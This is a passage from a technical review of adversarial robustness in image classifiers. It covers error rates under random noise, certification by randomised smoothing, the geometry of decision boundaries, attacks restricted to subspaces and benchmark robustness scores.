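The gradient points straight at the boundary in this model, so the attack is easy to find. The attack is also nearly universal, since a perturbation that pushes one image 0.2 past the boundary almost certainly changes the label of any other image of that class. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for curved boundaries and other distributions, provided the boundary is not too steep relative to a flat surface.

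The gap between the classes is essential. In a variant of the model where each class fills half of a ball and the two flat faces touch, a typical image is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the boundary. A random perturbation of length 1 moves the image toward or away from the boundary by a similar amount, and about a quarter of such perturbations change the label, however large $n$ is. Random noise can therefore reveal the weakness of a classifier with no margin, but even a modest margin is enough to hide it.

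Sutton and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks. The attack moved each image in a straight line along the gradient of the loss until the network made an error. For every image on which this worked, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the attack's length.

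The table shows results for test images. The last three columns give the share of attackable images that the network mislabelled after at least one of the 2,000 perturbations. For the first three datasets, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Attack succeeded | Random, 2 times as long | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
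| Fashion MNIST | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

Even these figures overstate the danger of random noise, because a single failure in 2,000 tries is enough to count. In one example, a perturbation of length 0.39 made a network mislabel an aeroplane, but only 4 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 3.9 did.

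### How the two results fit together

Ford and colleagues conclude that errors under noise imply nearby adversarial examples, while Sutton and colleagues conclude that noise almost never reveals such examples. Both conclusions follow from the same flat boundary, but the two groups hold different quantities fixed as the number of coordinates grows.

When a boundary lies 0.1 from an image, noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate causes errors 16% of the time at any resolution. Noise with a fixed total length of 1 is spread more thinly as the number of coordinates grows, so its error rate falls from 16% with 100 coordinates to about 1.5 in 100 million with 3,072. Sutton and colleagues tie the length of their noise to the length of the attack, so at high resolution each pixel changes very little. Ford and colleagues use noise that is far longer than the attacks, often by a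 factor of 20 or more.

Random perturbations caused errors more often than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would. With perturbations ten times as long as the attack's, the theorem implies that at most about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images should fail at least once in 2,000 tries, but 41% did. This is most likely because the attack searched along a single line and missed closer errors. Half of the images would fail if the nearest boundary were at about 60% of the distance the attack found. For the aeroplane, 4 failures in 2,000 correspond to a flat boundary at 0.20, about half the length of the attack.

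On ImageNet, a weak attack is a less convincing explanation. The failure rate of 2.5% is low, but for noise to hit a flat boundary even once in 2,000 tries, the boundary would have to be roughly ten times closer than the attack suggested. In those few images, the noise may have reached boundaries that curve towards the image or lie in quite different directions.

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved robustness to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found little benefit. Sutton and colleagues added noise drawn uniformly between −a and a to each coordinate. Averaged over nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy on test images fell from 93.3% without noise to 88.6% at a = 0.5 and 84.1% at a = 1. The average length of a successful attack was 0.91 without noise, 0.82 at a = 0.5 and 1.01 at a = 1.

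Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups added noise. Ford and colleagues drew a new noise strength between zero and a maximum for each image, so their networks also saw nearly clean images. Their ImageNet network, trained with a maximum σ of 0.4, lost only 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. Sutton and colleagues used noise of practically the same length every time. The attacks also differed, and a search along one line can easily give a wrong result for a network whose gradients have changed.

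### Testing by random sampling

Random sampling can miss errors that lie close to an image. If a flat boundary is 0.5 from the image, noise with σ = 0.1 crosses it with probability Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. A tester who draws 10,000 noisy copies has a 0.3% chance of seeing an error, and needs about 10 million copies for a 95% chance. The noise rarely crosses the boundary even though, for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, its length is about 39, nearly 80 times the distance to the boundary.

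Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that the nearest error is far away. If 2,000 noisy copies cause no errors, the error rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, and a flat boundary must be at least 3σ away. Testing 100,000 copies without an error raises this minimum distance only to 4σ. Splitting methods like that of Webb and colleagues can measure much smaller error rates, but they could also miss a small region of errors next to the image.

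Using stronger noise is usually a better use of the tester's time than taking more samples. With σ = 0.2, the boundary at 0.5 causes errors 0.6% of the time, and a thousand copies are enough to detect them. The tester can then use the formula to estimate the distance. The estimate depends on the assumption that the boundary is flat, which becomes less plausible as the noise gets stronger and fails badly for the MNIST network.

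Noise tests can still help expose defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had seemed robust only because they hid the gradient from attackers. None lowered the error rate under Gaussian noise, so this simple test would have raised doubts about them early.

### Randomised smoothing

For ordinary networks, an error rate under random noise does not guarantee anything about the distance from the original image to the nearest error. To obtain a guarantee, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier from the original network, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier gives an image the label that the base classifier most often gives to noisy copies of that image.

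Suppose the base classifier gives label A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and no other label to more than a share $p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within the Euclidean distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With two labels, this radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If σ is 0.1 and 99% of noisy copies get label A, the radius is 0.23. The isoperimetric inequality gave the same number as an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error of the base classifier, whereas here it is a lower limit on the distance from the image to the nearest change in the smoothed label.

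The proof for two labels has three steps:

1. Move the image by a vector r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the smoothed label stays the same as long as more than half of the moved cloud still gets label A.
2. Among all base classifiers that give A to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, find the one that gives A to the smallest share of the moved cloud. This worst case has a flat boundary perpendicular to r.
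3. For this classifier, the share after the move is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|r\|/\sigma)$. It stays above one half as long as $\|r\|$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The proof makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size or design. The shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the base classifier could have the worst-case boundary. For a two-label linear classifier, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

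The base classifier may still have errors arbitrarily close to the image, because the certificate does not cover it. The certificate also depends on sampling, since $p_A$ cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get label A and the tester accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, $p_A$ is at least 0.99993 and the two-label radius is 3.8σ. With ten million copies, the radius is 4.8σ, so using a hundred times as many copies increases it by only about a quarter.

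Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on noise may need exponentially many samples to find a single error. They are right about methods that use noise to search for errors of the original network, but smoothing only requires evidence that these errors are rare under the noise, and the vote among noisy copies then limits their influence. The main drawback of a larger radius is that it requires a larger σ, so the base classifier has to recognise noisier images.

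That drawback was substantial in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results. The certified accuracy in the table is the approximate share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
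| Best σ for this radius | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The base classifier usually has to train on noisy images to reach even these figures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that a network that cannot handle Gaussian noise tends to perform poorly when smoothed.

The radius does not depend explicitly on n, but it can still grow with resolution because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. If an image doubles in width and height by copying pixels, averaging each block of four halves the noise, so a suitable network can tolerate twice the σ and get twice the certified radius. The MSE stays the same, as it did for the best possible classifier on Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits.

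*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification because it scales to large networks, but says it usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes this much computation as prohibitive and argues that even a false certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. These criticisms favor the competing method that *LipNeXt* proposes, whose guarantees involve no sampling, but both weaknesses follow directly from estimating $p_A$ from random samples.

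## Decision boundaries around test images, and what adversarial training changes

The formula that turns an error rate under noise into a distance works only if the boundary near an image is roughly flat. Paiton and colleagues examined the shape of this boundary by searching for errors in many directions around the same image.

### Fifty directions from one image

They used 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, ten per class, all of which their networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they first looked for the shortest perturbation that produced any wrong label. They then looked for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50. Every altered photograph had to stay inside the cube. As with any attack, the lengths are only upper bounds.

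The main comparison was between two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training against Euclidean perturbations of up to 0.5. The table shows how many photographs out of 100 got a wrong label within a given distance. These numbers are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
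|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, nearly every photograph has an error within 0.25 along the first direction, and most have one within 0.25 along the tenth. The distance to an error keeps growing slowly up to the fiftieth direction, with most of the growth in the first few. The perturbations become noticeable at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

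Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random mixtures of the directions they had found for each photograph. The boundary was usually about as close along these mixtures as along the original directions, though in a few cases it was much farther away. They left out mixtures whose boundary lay outside the cube, up to 60% of them for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Those boundaries are probably farther away, so the typical distance is likely longer than their averages suggest.

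Two much larger networks, both WideResNet-70s, gave similar results. The training method affected the distances far more than the architecture did.

### Broad regions or isolated pockets

A linear classifier with ten labels could not produce 50 such directions. Nine flat boundaries separate an image's label from the other nine, and each boundary has only one direction perpendicular to it. After the search has covered these nine directions, every remaining direction runs parallel to all the boundaries and never reaches an error. An inexact search might leave a few more usable directions, but their lengths would soon become very large. Since the search found 50 short directions for every photograph, the boundaries of these networks must be curved.

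Paiton and colleagues conclude from their results that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions. If the examples lay in isolated pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues had guessed, most mixtures of two successful directions would miss them. Paiton and colleagues also reject the idea that a few sharp spikes of the boundary cause the problem. Their account seems right for CIFAR-10, although they measured where the regions begin and not how far they extend beyond the boundary.

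Broad regions are compatible with the low error rates under random noise, because the boundary is close in only 50 of the 3,072 directions. On average, a noise vector has only about $\sqrt{50/3072}$, or 13%, of its length within any fixed set of 50 perpendicular directions. Noise of length 1 therefore moves the photograph by only about 0.13 in the directions that matter here.

The evidence from MNIST is weaker. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of 500 digits. In an ordinary network, about 98% of digits had an error within a distance of 2 along the first direction, but only about 5% had one along the tenth. Many directions leave the cube before they reach a boundary because most pixels in these images are completely black or white.

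*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already estimated the number of perpendicular adversarial directions, using a linear approximation of the loss. That method clipped pixel values to the valid range after constructing the directions, which changes the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues tried the method on 100 MNIST digits, no pair of directions stayed exactly perpendicular, so the older estimates are unreliable.

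### Curvature

The principal curvatures of a boundary measure how sharply it bends in different directions. A curvature of 2 means the boundary bends like a circle of radius 0.5. At a sideways distance of 0.1 from the point where a flat surface touches it, the boundary is about 0.01 away from that surface.

A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Paiton and colleagues computed them for 50 photographs, at the boundary points along the first ten directions. The calculation needs second derivatives, so they trained networks with a smooth activation function. They also derived their own curvature formula and checked it on simple surfaces, because earlier papers had used several different formulas, mostly without deriving them.

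At every point, the boundary bent towards the photograph in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved near the photographs than halfway between two photographs of different classes. It also bent much more along the adversarial directions than along random ones. In the ordinary network, the average curvature near the photographs tended to be negative, meaning the boundary bent away from them overall.

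Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, especially in the adversarial directions. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network still departed the most from the noise formula, which might be expected to work better when boundaries are flatter. The reason may be that several boundaries lay at similar distances.

### Which classes lie nearby

Adversarial training does seem to increase the number of classes that can be reached from an image. For each photograph, Paiton and colleagues recorded the wrong labels along all 50 directions and calculated their entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same label and rises as the directions spread more evenly over different labels.

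Averaged over the ten classes, the entropy was 1.52 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.70 for the adversarially trained one. It rose for eight classes and fell for birds and ships. In the larger architecture, the average rose only from 1.59 to 1.66, and the entropy fell for four classes. The changes for individual classes were also inconsistent between architectures. For cats, the entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in the smaller architecture but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the larger one. With only ten photographs per class and one trained network of each kind, the results for individual classes may be mostly due to chance.

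Paiton and colleagues take the more even spread to mean that the nearest classes tend to be less similar in meaning. But the perturbations looked more meaningful after adversarial training. For example, when the adversarially trained network mistook an altered ship for a car, the perturbation had added shapes that looked like wheels.

The length of a perturbation was a poor predictor of whether it would also fool a person. A person could mistake one ship for a car after a perturbation of length 1.12, while a horse was still clearly a horse after one of length 1.20. Some of the remaining errors counted against a robust network may therefore involve images whose correct label is unclear.

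### Attacks confined to part of the input

An attacker who controls only some of a system's inputs, say 50 of 500, may be unable to use the most vulnerable directions. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They drew a new random subspace for each image and allowed PGD to change the image only within it. In the main experiments, the subspace was a random selection of pixel values. They tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with clean accuracies of about 99%, 92% and 73%.

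Suppose the subspace has d of the n dimensions and the attacker may use perturbations up to a length ε in a given norm. The success rate then depended almost entirely on the single number

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q},$$

where q is 1 for the l-infinity norm and 2 for the Euclidean norm. An attacker with access to a tenth of the coordinates therefore needs ten times the l-infinity limit, or 3.2 times the Euclidean length, to succeed as often as one with access to all of them. With access to a hundredth, the factors are 100 and 10.

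The same formula holds for a linear classifier. The sum of the absolute weights limits how much an l-infinity attack of a given size can change the classifier's output, and a random tenth of the coordinates has on average a tenth of this sum. For Euclidean attacks, the formula matches Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard's earlier result on random subspaces.

The formula was less accurate for the l1 norm, where it predicts that the size of the subspace makes no difference. In a linear classifier, the best l1 attack changes only the coordinate with the largest weight, and a random subset of coordinates may not include it. The effect should still be small. With Gaussian weights and 150,528 coordinates, an attacker with access to a random 1% of them would need a perturbation about 1.3 times as large as with access to all of them.

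For the ImageNet network, the success rate fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the coordinates. This is probably because ordinary networks are so fragile that many of the changes the experiment allowed were far larger than an unrestricted attacker needs. When the attacker controls few enough coordinates, the range of pixel values prevents the attack. An attack that needs to change every coordinate by 4/255 would have to change a tenth of them by 0.16 each, or a hundredth of them by 1.57 each, which is more than the difference between black and white.

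Godfrey and colleagues see these results as support for the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear around their inputs. They also compare the results with the theory of Shafahi and colleagues, which suggests that the success of Euclidean attacks should not depend on d. They do not call the mismatch a contradiction, because the theory consists of a chain of inequalities. Trained networks are also far more fragile than the theory requires, so there is little reason to expect them to follow its scaling.

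The bending that Paiton and colleagues found is consistent with near-linearity in random directions, because the boundaries were much flatter in those directions. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the formula gives a required Euclidean length about 7.8 times as large when the perturbation is restricted to a random 50-dimensional subspace as when it is unrestricted. In the 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues selected, the boundary was close in most cases.

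### The volume near a boundary

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* describes a way to estimate how much boundary there is around an image, which the distance from the image to the boundary does not indicate. The estimate uses the volume of the region close to the boundary. For a small distance ε, the points within ε of a smooth surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area. This approximation is the first term of a formula that Weyl published in 1939, and the later terms depend on curvature.

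To estimate the volume, the researchers drew 100,000 random points from part of the cube and attacked each with a single gradient step. The share of points that changed label gives a lower bound on the share of the volume close to the boundary, because the step can miss a boundary within reach. The step used an l-infinity limit of 0.003 or less, while Weyl's formula uses Euclidean distance. For a randomly oriented flat boundary in many dimensions, the two distances have a nearly constant ratio, so the choice of norm should change only the scale of the results.

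The researchers proposed measuring the volume in the whole cube, in boxes around the training images, and in boxes around points on the boundary between training images of different classes. The boxes usually extended 0.2 from their centre in every coordinate. The figures for the whole cube were too noisy, so the researchers left them out of their main results.

They then trained networks with dropout rates from 0 to 0.5 in the last hidden layer, using ten random starts for each rate. The table gives the results for convolutional networks. Adam is a common variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

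| Data and training method | Dropout rate with the best test accuracy | Dropout rate with the least volume near training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | Still improving at the highest rates | Still falling at the highest rates |
| MNIST, Adam | About 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fashion MNIST, Adam | 0.3–0.4 | About 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2–0.3 |

The networks that were most accurate on new images had nearly the least boundary around their training images. But the volume between classes generally rose with the dropout rate, so a network could become more accurate while the boundary between its classes became more complicated.

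Fully connected networks were less consistent. On MNIST they were most accurate at a dropout rate of about 0.1, and the volume near the training images was smallest at roughly the same rate. But as the dropout rate rose, the volume between classes fell when the networks were trained with SGD and rose when they were trained with Adam.

These results don't fully justify the claim in the paper's abstract that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy for convolutional networks. Only one of the two measures was lowest near the best accuracy, and the experiments varied only the dropout rate. The measure near training images is perhaps easier to interpret as a kind of robustness, because it gives the share of noisy training images whose label a tiny gradient step can change.

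### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, scores them with AutoAttack. In its main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An older copy of this ranking, which Carlini reproduces in *Initial Query*, lists a convolutional network from 2023 first, with 93.27% accuracy on clean images and 71.07% under attack. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had about 47% accuracy under attacks of the same size.

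Progress since 2023 seems to have been slower. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a WideResNet-94-16 now leads the ranking, so its accuracy under attack should be above 71.07%. The network in second place in the older copy, with 70.69%, has dropped only to fifth. The 98 robust models that *VanillaBench* takes from this ranking date from 2018 to 2024.

Smaller networks are much less robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes results for a defence on a WideResNet-34-10, a medium-sized network. The defended network correctly classified 86.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images and slightly less than 50% under the strongest attacks. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 61.1% and less than 24%.

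These scores apply only to one norm and one limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 ranking, whose published accuracies under attack ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%. It reports that tests in several norms exposed failures that a test in a single norm would have missed.

The robust ImageNet classifier described at the start of the report is a useful reference point, though not necessarily the best available. It is 53.6% accurate under AutoAttack with half the perturbation limit used for CIFAR-10.

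Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and the loss is easiest to see in networks that differ only in their training. Of Paiton and colleagues' two ResNet-50s, the ordinarily trained one classified 95.25% of clean images correctly and the adversarially trained one 90.83%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. Separate rankings of robust and ordinary models are harder to compare because, as *VanillaBench* notes, the architectures also differ.

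Training and testing also take a lot of computation. The network with 71.07% trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand times as many as in CIFAR-10's own training set. With ten PGD steps per image, each step of adversarial training takes about 11 times as much computation as a step of ordinary training. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ran its attacks on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those in the ranking.

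Models that combine images and language are still sensitive to small changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked CLIP classifiers on 400-pixel ResynthDB images, and even the most resistant one failed on 90% of the images after a root-mean-square change of less than half a brightness level. However, that task probably depends on unusually fine detail.

The 2026 study of 12 models that process both images and text recorded successful targeted attacks on all of them. A brief search found no comparable success rates for the newest commercial models, so it is unclear whether they are harder to fool.
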